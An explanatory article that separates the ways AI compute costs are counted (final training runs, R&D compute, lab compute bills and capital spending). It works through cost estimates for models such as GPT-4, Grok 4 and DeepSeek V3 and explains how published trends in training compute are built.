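# Separating training, inference and capital spending in forecasts of AI progress

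## Four ways of counting what AI costs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on large numbers of specialized chips. In this field, *compute* means the computing work that AI takes, or the capacity to do that work, and people count it in arithmetic operations, chips or dollars. The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles public data on the industry, estimates that OpenAI used between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024.

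Developers need compute for two broad purposes, training and inference. In training, a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well. In inference, the finished model answers the people who use it. Models have tended to improve as developers put more compute into training, so forecasters use figures for compute and spending on it to estimate when AI will gain a particular ability. Economists and investors use figures that look the same, but often are not, to ask how long the growth can last. "The cost of AI" may refer to the cost of one training run, a company's research, everything that company pays for computing, or the buildings and chips, which usually belong to somebody else.

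### From one training run to a whole data center

The smallest of these quantities is the cost of the *final training run*, which produces a released model and includes later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful attempts). This is usually what people mean by the cost of training a particular model. It excludes anything the developer tried beforehand.

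*R&D compute* is all the computing a company uses to develop models, including final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, say that before a final run begins, companies use compute for experiments at various scales, tests of ideas, synthetic data (training material that a model generates) and models they never release. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who already knows what works can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost.

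The *lab compute bill* is the previous measure plus *inference compute*, the computing that serves customers and free users. ("Labs" are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that develop the most advanced models.) In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The bill does not include salaries or other costs.

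Some computing costs are hard to assign to a lab, because cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, also sell the labs' models to their own customers. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve those customers and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, paid for none of the chips and booked a fifth of the revenue. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the choice between these treatments can change an estimate of either lab's compute by around 10 to 25 percent.

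A final run is part of R&D compute, which is part of the lab compute bill. *Capital spending*, or capex, is money spent on assets that are used for several years, such as chips, servers and data centers. It does not fit into this sequence. Usually a different company pays it, before the lab's computing starts.

### Buying chips and paying for a year of them

The chips in the world's data centers are a stock, while yearly spending on chips is a flow. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the stock of chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measures the flow as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown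 about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Accountants also separate capital spending from *operating expense*, which covers the costs of a given period, such as electricity, repairs, wages and rent. For the owner of an AI data center, capital spending is far larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an upfront cost of $38 billion and running costs of $0.9 billion a year for a typical one-gigawatt site, so the upfront cost equals about 42 years of running costs.

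Charging all $38 billion to the first year would overstate that year's cost and understate the cost of later years. Accountants therefore *amortize* the price, spreading it over the asset's useful life and charging a share to each year or task. The simplest method is to charge equal shares. Epoch AI's model of data center costs instead multiplies the price by a factor that also includes the return investors expect on their money. For servers and networking, the factor is 0.24 a year. The annual cost depends heavily on how long the equipment is assumed to last. For the one-gigawatt site, it is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

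The same reasoning applies to a single training run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had an amortized training cost of $40 million, which counts only electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. By their estimate, buying the hardware cost about $800 million. They recommend the amortized cost for studying the economics of training and deploying models over time, and the purchase price for judging how much capital a newcomer needs and how much it could lose.

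### Why labs rent

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own enormous amounts of hardware, but the two labs get only part of it. SpaceX trains its own models and rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

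Labs rent chips mainly because of money. The largest labs are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes this as substantially beyond their current profits and potentially beyond what they can raise. The big cloud companies can draw on older, profitable businesses, and if one customer leaves, they can rent the chips to another. Renting also has risks. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its competitors as well as its suppliers, and could put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's.

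Rent is an operating expense, and compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion. The much larger figure in the headlines, $542 billion to $567 billion, is the total of its *compute commitments*, or contracts to pay for capacity in future years. Some of these contracts begin as late as 2031, and none of the total has been spent yet. It equals about fourteen years of payments at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic has also begun to arrange data centers for itself, but its partners secure the site and the power, and Anthropic leases the computing from them for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

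### One data center in four ledgers

Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data center that will last five years. Spread evenly, that is $2 billion of depreciation a year. The company rents the whole site to one lab for $3 billion a year. Of that rent, $1 billion goes to serving customers, $1.8 billion to experiments, data generation and unreleased models, and $0.2 billion to the final training run of the model the lab releases.

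| Quantity | Who pays | What the money covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Cloud company | The whole site, for five years | $10 billion, once |
| Lab compute bill | Lab | One year's use of the site | $3 billion |
| R&D compute | Lab | Experiments, data, unreleased models and the final run | $2 billion |
| Final training run | Lab | The released model | $0.2 billion |

A journalist could report any of these four amounts as the cost of AI, though all four describe the same chips and the largest is fifty times the smallest. The year's rent pays for the equivalent of about 122 days of the entire site for serving customers, 219 days for experiments and other research, and 24 days for the final run. These proportions are realistic, since Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

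The cloud company's yearly charge and the lab's R&D compute are both $2 billion only by coincidence. The charge is a fifth of the purchase price, and R&D compute is two thirds of the rent. The $1 billion gap between the charge and the rent has to cover electricity, repairs, staff, the cost of capital and the cloud company's profit. At the ratio in Epoch AI's one-gigawatt estimate, running costs would take only about $0.24 billion of it.

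The $0.2 billion figure for the final run is a rental price. It is also defensible to charge the run with 24 days of amortized hardware, as an owner would, which gives about $0.13 billion. Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap in real data, where cloud rental prices gave costs about twice as large, on average, as amortized hardware and energy.

Dollars also divide in different proportions from operations. *Utilization*, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, tends to be lower in research, where machines sit idle between runs, jobs fail and engineers debug. The final run takes 10 percent of the invented lab's R&D dollars. If its utilization is twice that of the other research, it performs 18 percent of the R&D operations.

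Now suppose the cloud company builds one such site at the start of every year and rents each one to the lab on the same terms. Capital spending stays at $10 billion a year. The lab's bill climbs from $3 billion to $15 billion by the fifth year, when five sites are running, and levels off once the oldest site retires. If the cloud company instead doubles its building each year, its capital spending in the third year is $40 billion, while the yearly charge on everything it owns is $14 billion and the lab's bill is $21 billion. During a boom, then, capital spending far exceeds what customers pay to use the chips, and how the two compare in a single year depends mostly on how fast building is growing.

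### Counting the same chips twice

Adding the cloud company's $10 billion to the lab's $3 billion counts the same chips twice, because the cloud company recovers its $10 billion through the lab's rent. If $6 billion of the purchase price goes to Nvidia, adding Nvidia's sales as well brings the total to $19 billion for a site that cost $10 billion. The overlap is large in practice. Epoch AI estimates that around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, the companies that report most of the capital spending.

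Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested significant money in Anthropic, as Forlini notes, and they also collect rent from it. Adding up the investments and rents may therefore count the same dollars twice.

Counts of chips can also double-count, but this is fairly easy to fix. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each lab uses and leaves out whatever a parent company rents to outsiders, so a chip that Google rents to Anthropic counts for Anthropic and not for Google DeepMind. Double counting is harder to remove from dollar figures. Subtracting the labs' bills from capital spending would not work, because a year's rent corresponds to only part of several years' purchases. Capital spending also covers a good deal that no lab is using yet. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the AI capital spending of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026, part of it for future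 capacity and for the upkeep of existing systems. Customers other than the labs use AI compute too. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

### Dating capabilities and arguing for limits

Forecasters use these figures in two main ways. One is to forecast when AI will gain new capabilities. A forecaster estimates the FLOP in the final training runs of past models, extends the trend and predicts when a run will be large enough to produce a given capability. The calculation also includes *algorithmic progress*, the gain from methods that produce a more capable model with the same compute. Physical training compute multiplied by this gain is *effective compute*. A run with ten times the FLOP of an earlier one and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

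The final run matters to forecasts of AI progress because it makes the model, and R&D compute matters because many of the better methods come from experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, therefore projects how a leading company will divide its compute, including 35 percent for research experiments and 20 percent for synthetic data. Compute allocation is also one of three measures that Anthropic published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A forecaster who mistook the invented lab's whole bill for the cost of its final run would overstate that cost fifteenfold.

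The other use is to argue that growth must stop. Capital spending is the natural figure for this argument, because someone has to pay for chips before they can run. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the leading labs have taken over the capacity that others now use, quadrupling their compute each year would require capital spending to more than double annually, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Epoch does not predict a halt in AI progress, because flat capital spending can still enlarge the stock of chips for years.

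Arguments about limits go wrong when they compare one company's capital spending with another company's income. Suppose the invented lab's customers pay it $2 billion a year. The lab owes only the $3 billion rent, so comparing its revenue with the $10 billion data center overstates its shortfall. Inference costs the lab $1 billion, so its *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 50 percent. Its revenue is still $1 billion less than its compute bill, and it has to raise the difference from investors or cut its research.

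## Estimating the cost of a single training run

Developers seldom publish what a training run cost them, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. Nearly all outsiders start by counting *chip-hours*, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. They then put a price on each chip-hour, which depends on whether they are estimating the costs of the chips' owner, a tenant who rents them, or a company that must also pay its researchers. Cottier and colleagues developed a method for each case.

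### Wear, rent or the whole project

Their $40 million figure for GPT-4 comes from the method they prefer, *amortized hardware and energy*. It starts with the price of one chip, multiplies that by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, such as memory and ordinary processors, and then by 1.23 to cover the network that joins the servers. Nvidia's A100 chip sold for $15,000 in 2020, so each one cost about $30,000 with its share of the server and network included.

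Cottier and colleagues then assume that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year, because newer chips do more computing for the same money. The charge for the run is:

*hardware cost = value per chip when training starts × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32*

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the 0.32 is the share of its value that a chip would lose in a year if it kept losing value at its initial rate. Because the loss slows as the value shrinks, a chip loses only 28 percent in a full year, but the difference is small over a run of a few months. If training starts a year after the A100 became available, each chip's share of the cluster is worth about $22,000, and each hour of training uses up about 81 cents of that value. The cost of electricity is added to this, and is the product of the hardware's rated power, the share of that power it typically draws, an allowance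 for cooling, the number of hours and the price per kilowatt-hour.

Google's own AI chips, TPUs, have no purchase price because Google does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues valued each TPU at about $5,000, which is between its estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. Their estimates for Google's models are therefore less certain than the rest.

The *rental* method multiplies the chip-hours by what a cloud company would charge for them, and adds nothing for electricity or networking. Cottier and colleagues used the price for a three-year commitment, because they found from requested quotes that customers often negotiate well below the posted rate. The rental method suits developers that rent their chips, and is often the only option for outsiders who know little beyond the chip-hours. It tends to overstate costs for a developer that owns its chips or has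 a private deal with a cloud company.

Cottier and colleagues' *full development* method estimates the cost of developing a model from scratch. It multiplies the chip-hours by a factor for experiments and failed runs, with a median of 2.2, and adds the researchers' pay. To estimate the pay, they counted the contributors named on the model's paper, assumed that a typical one spent a fifth of their working time on the model, and valued a year of full-time work at a median of $330,000, including company shares. This method needs the most guesswork of those they used, and they applied it to only four models.

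GPT-4 is one of the four, and its estimated cost depends heavily on the method. The rental figure comes from the 2024 edition of Stanford University's yearly AI Index report, as republished by the data graphics website Voronoi.

| Way of counting | What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | Final run | $40 million |
| Cloud rental | Final run | over $78 million |
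| Full development, hardware only | Final run, experiments and fine-tuning | $90 million |
| Full development, with staff and energy | The same, plus electricity and researchers' pay | roughly $140–190 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | All the hardware, bought outright | $800 million |

In the four models, hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the full development cost, including staff, so $90 million of hardware implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million. Researchers accounted for 29 to 49 percent and electricity for 2 to 6 percent. Excluding equity, the researchers' share falls to between 19 and 33 percent.

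These estimates are imprecise. Cottier and colleagues give their amortized estimates for models trained on Nvidia chips a 90 percent range of 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. They could check the methods against only two models whose developers had disclosed costs. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an openly published model of similar size, the disclosed budget implied about $1.2 million, between the two estimates but nearer the amortized one. Both models are small by current standards, and the two checks are not enough to show which method is better.

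### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of a final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 2.9, for models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. On average, AI chips made up 44 percent of that cost, other server components 29 percent, networking 17 percent and energy 9 percent.

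The estimated growth rate stayed close to 2.4 under most changes of method. The rental method gave 2.5. The first version of the study, summarized in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024), covered 45 models instead of 41 and also found 2.4. Excluding the models trained on TPUs made the largest difference, raising the rate to about 3. Nobody outside Google knows what a TPU costs, so the 2.4 estimate is less certain than its narrow range suggests.

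The data in that study end in 2023. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still put the growth in training costs at 2.4-fold a year, but its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 3.5-fold. This is close to what Epoch AI's other figures imply. It estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year and that the computing a dollar of chips buys grows 1.49-fold, so costs would grow about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49).

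Tracking individual models gives a slower growth rate. Dror Poleg charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month, and by July 2026 the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. GPT-4 came out 40 months earlier, so the cost grew about twofold a year. The chart covers only models with a cost estimate, so it would miss an expensive run whose developer disclosed nothing.

Forecasts of training cost depend heavily on which of these growth rates is used. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. Two more years of growth would raise that to about $2 billion if costs double each year, $2.8 billion if they grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, and $6 billion if they grow by a factor of 3.5. Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The public estimates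 in Poleg's chart were still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026.

### From operations to dollars

When nobody has disclosed the chip-hours, an estimator can sometimes calculate them from the number of chips and the length of the run. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, and assumed a run of 90 to 165 days. Multiplying chips by hours gives between 86 million and 396 million chip-hours.

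More often the estimator begins with the number of operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives a rule for language models: six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). Denain and Wu convert operations into money with this formula:

*cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

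A chip's peak speed times its utilization gives the operations it completes per second, and multiplying by 3,600 gives operations per hour. Dividing the training run's total operations by that hourly figure gives the chip-hours needed, and multiplying those by the price per chip-hour gives the cost in dollars.

The top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The H100 and the H800, a version for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, both have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25 percent utilization, one chip completes about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations in an hour, so the run needs about 56 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $112 million.

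The 25 percent utilization and $2 price are both uncertain, and Denain and Wu allow ranges of 15 to 35 percent and $1.50 to $3.00. The training run would cost about $60 million at 35 percent and $1.50, and about $281 million at 15 percent and $3.00, but utilization and price are unlikely to both be at these extremes. Denain and Wu treat each range as the middle 80 percent of plausible values. If utilization and price vary independently, the middle 80 percent of plausible costs runs from about $75 million to $225 million.

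Their utilization range is fairly low because they chose it for the H800. For large training runs in general, Epoch AI's guide gives 30 to 50 percent. At 40 percent utilization, the same run costs about $70 million.

The count of operations may be further off than utilization or price. Epoch AI labels the compute figures in its database by confidence. "Confident" figures should be right to within a factor of three, "likely" ones to within ten and "speculative" ones to within about thirty. GPT-4's figure is labeled speculative because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Even if utilization and price were known exactly, an uncertainty of a factor of three would turn the $112 million estimate into a range of $37 million to $337 million.

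### Why reinforcement learning takes more chip time

Most operations in a traditional training run go to *pretraining*, in which the model processes existing text. Because the text is known in advance, chips can process long stretches of it in parallel and stay busy. Reinforcement learning is largely inference, because the model must generate attempts at a task before they can be rewarded, and it generates them one token at a time. For each token, a chip fetches the model's parameters and cached data about the text so far from memory, then does comparatively little arithmetic. The chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its utilization is lower than in pretraining.

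Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1 to 10 percent in its appendix. If half of the 5 × 10²⁵ operations are reinforcement learning and the other half run at 25 percent utilization, the whole run costs $126 million at $2 an hour when reinforcement learning reaches 20 percent utilization. The cost rises to $337 million at 5 percent and about $1.5 billion at 1 percent.

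This mattered little while developers did only a small amount of reinforcement learning. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. An estimate that applies a pretraining utilization to every operation in such a run will be too low.

Grok 4 also shows how much the two methods of estimating cost can differ. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known model, and 246 million H100-hours. These figures imply that the chips ran at about 57 percent of peak speed, which is above Epoch AI's normal range even before allowing for reinforcement learning. At 25 percent, the same operations would take 562 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 billion, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate. Both the FLOP and chip-hour figures depend on xAI's public statements,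 which Epoch AI says are often vague. One possible explanation for the high implied speed is that xAI measures reinforcement learning in chip time, and converting that time into operations at the speed of pretraining would make the count too high.

The cost estimate for Grok 4 is based on chip-hours, so an error in the estimated number of operations would not affect it. Epoch AI got $490 million both from rental prices and from depreciation of purchased hardware plus electricity. The two methods usually differ by a factor of two, but here they agreed, probably because H100 rental prices had fallen to around $2 an hour.

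### What rising rents do to the estimate

H100 rents then rose. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys buyers and sellers of AI computing, puts a one-year contract for an H100 at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for coding agents and image generation had filled the spare capacity, and higher memory prices had made new servers more expensive. Short rentals later cost even more. According to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), the trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on September 7, up from $2.69 a month earlier.

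The estimated cost depends on which rental price is used, even within a single week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a mid-October index of completed deals, at $2.74 an hour, with the median price advertised by 34 providers, $3.53. The table applies each price to the same 56 million chip-hours.

| Type of price for an H100 | Date | Per hour | Cost of the run |
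|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 | $95 million |
| One-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 | $132 million |
| Ornn index | September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | $184 million |
| Completed deals | Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $154 million |
| Advertised median | Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $198 million |

Every row describes the same run, with the same chips and number of operations. Someone who compared a 2025 cost at contract prices with a 2026 cost at advertised prices would see spending double and might conclude that training runs had grown. Rents can also fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a glut that built up within a few weeks.

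The largest labs mostly do not pay current market prices for chips. SemiAnalysis found that they dominate the market for four- to five-year contracts, reserving tens of thousands of chips at a time. A lab training a model in late 2026 may therefore be paying a rate it agreed to in 2024. That contract rate is the right one for estimating the lab's spending, while the current market price is a better guide to what the run would cost a newcomer.

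The hourly price and peak speed in the formula must also be for the same chip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, at $9.52 an hour in late November. Combining that price with the peak speed of an H100 would give $535 million for the example run, which is too high because B200s would need far fewer hours.

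The shortage also makes the amortized method less reliable. The method assumes that a chip loses 28 percent of its value each year, so after three years it should be worth about 38 percent of what it cost. But SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier. In such a market, the method counts a loss of value that has not happened and omits the rent an owner gives up by using the chips for its own training.

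### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as the leading American ones on many tests. DeepSeek trained it on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training cost at $5.576 million, using the rental method with an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
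|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours are plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but is a *mixture of experts*, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model, in this case 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's rule. Spread over the pretraining hours, that is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second. This is an ordinary utilization, 23 percent of the peak speed that Denain and Wu use for the 8-bit arithmetic in which DeepSeek did much of the training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different model of training costs and predicts a similar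 total, about 2.5 million chip-hours. Its dollar estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price per chip-hour.

DeepSeek states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one feature of a design to see how much it contributed.) The savings in V3 came largely from such research, including work on two design features that DeepSeek had already tested in its earlier model, V2. During the last stage of training, DeepSeek also transferred reasoning skills to V3 from one of its R1 models, whose training cost is not in the table.

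Many readers took the $5.6 million as the price of building a competitive AI model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models for academic readers, compares it with $50–100 million for GPT-4 and calls V3 significantly more cost-efficient. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with roughly $100 million for GPT-4o. Neither comparison shows that the two figures cover the same costs.

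DeepSeek V3 was still much cheaper to train than comparable models. At rental prices, GPT-4 cost about 14 times as much, but OpenAI had finished training it more than two years earlier, on older chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a closer match that Meta released in 2024. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train it, 11 times as many as DeepSeek needed for a model that performed as well or better. At $2 an hour, Meta's run would cost $62 million and DeepSeek's $5.6 million. The $5.6 million covers only the training run, though, and it was a mistake to treat it as the cost of the whole project.

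Even at the 2020 price of the older A100, including its share of servers and networking, 2,048 chips would cost about $62 million. That is 11 times the reported training cost, which leaves out the purchase of the hardware. The H800 is newer and probably cost more. The $62 million covers only the cluster for the final run, not the chips DeepSeek used for other work. If final runs took the same share of research spending at DeepSeek as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, its research computing for V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, before salaries.

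DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's main obstacle was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. "Money has never been the problem for us", he said in an interview that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes.

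## Reading the published trend in training compute

Forecasters usually extend a line through the largest runs on a chart that plots each model's training FLOP against its release date. The largest public source for such charts is Epoch AI's database, which covered over 3,700 models in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

### Which models get in

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires each model entered to have reliable documentation, to learn from data, and to have actually been trained. Epoch AI marks some entries as notable, for instance because they have more than 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, or set a record on a recognized *benchmark* (a standard test for comparing models). A model can also qualify as notable by its training cost. The threshold is $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If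 Grok 4 holds the record at $490 million, the threshold is about $5 million.

Epoch AI calls a model *frontier* if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The label depends only on the size of the training run, so a very capable model trained with little compute would not count.

Two other features of the database affect the trend line. When a developer has released several versions of a model, Epoch AI prefers to list the one that used the most compute. And a chart of training compute can include only models that have a compute estimate, so a famous model may be in the database but missing from the chart if its developer reveals nothing useful for making one.

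### How Epoch AI fills in the FLOP

If a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI enters that number. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the model's parameters and training data, because calculating from chips and hours also requires guessing how fully the chips were used.

The assumed utilization rate matters little when the developer has disclosed everything else. OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50 percent, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, about 1.7 times as much.

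When a model's size, data and hardware are unpublished, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models with known training compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. It then combines the results from many benchmarks with anything known about the developer's chips.

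Estimating training compute from benchmark scores can give too high a figure when a developer has unusually good training methods, because its models reach a given score with fewer operations. Epoch AI tries to limit the error by comparing only models of similar efficiency, but outsiders rarely know how efficient a closed model is. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since the estimates come from those scores.

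Some estimates rest on even less. The table shows three from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Parameter count and size of the training data | High-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Company remarks that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" | Low-precision |
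| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with the likely size of other models | Speculative |

The remarks about Claude 3.7 Sonnet support anything from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the published figure is close to the geometric mean of those two values. Epoch AI reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might match GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, and estimated its training compute at between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chart that plots each estimate as a single dot does not show these ranges.

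In the main database, the labels "confident", "likely" and "speculative" each correspond to a 90 percent interval, so the true value should fall outside the stated range for about one model in ten. A label describes the least certain of three entries: training compute, parameters and the size of the training data. A model can therefore be labeled "speculative" because the size of its training data is uncertain, even if its compute figure is reliable.

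### How fast the line rises

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The estimate is based on the five largest models at each point in time, whose compute has grown about 10,000-fold over the whole period.

Another widely used figure, "four to five times a year", comes from Epoch AI's 2024 review, which found that growth rate among notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies. The group's earlier study found about fourfold growth a year from 2010 to 2022.

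The compute used in a training run can grow because the developer uses more chips, runs them for longer or buys faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor, using models that were among the ten largest when they appeared.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
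| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Because the three factors multiply, each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. The natural logarithms of 1.69, 1.53 and 1.41 are 0.52, 0.43 and 0.34, which add up to 1.29, so the first factor's share is 40 percent.

Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group of models. The gap arises because many models have figures for only some of the factors. Among models with figures for all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilization may also have contributed. It rose about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch AI left it out because 22 models were too few.

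The shares also depend on which models count. Among the five largest, the contribution of extra chips rises from 40 to 48 percent.

Longer runs cannot keep contributing a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI expects, for economic reasons, that runs longer than about nine months are not worth it, and on current trends the largest language models will reach that length around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029). Training time for these models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If it stopped growing and nothing replaced it, annual growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites.

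### What the line measures

The published trend tracks the largest final training runs that outsiders can estimate. It leaves out the rest of a company's research compute, and it is a poor guide to spending because each dollar buys more computing every year.

Choosing the largest estimates also pushes the line up. If several models used the same compute and outsiders misjudge each one by a different amount, the models they overestimate most will look like the leaders, and the ones they underestimate will drop out of the top five. The effect is stronger in Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, which charts the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates. An estimate that is too high stays on that chart until a larger run passes it or Epoch AI revises it.

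Public evidence on leading closed models has become scarcer since early 2025, as Anthropic's models show. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a rough training cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and Epoch AI could convert that cost into operations. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, recorded a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. For Opus 4, released that May, Epoch AI could rely only on comparisons.

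At about the same time, very large runs became less common. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it disappointed many people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were no longer getting enough in return for scaling up pretraining. GPT-5, released later that year, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI saw this as part of a broader slowdown in the compute behind the best models.

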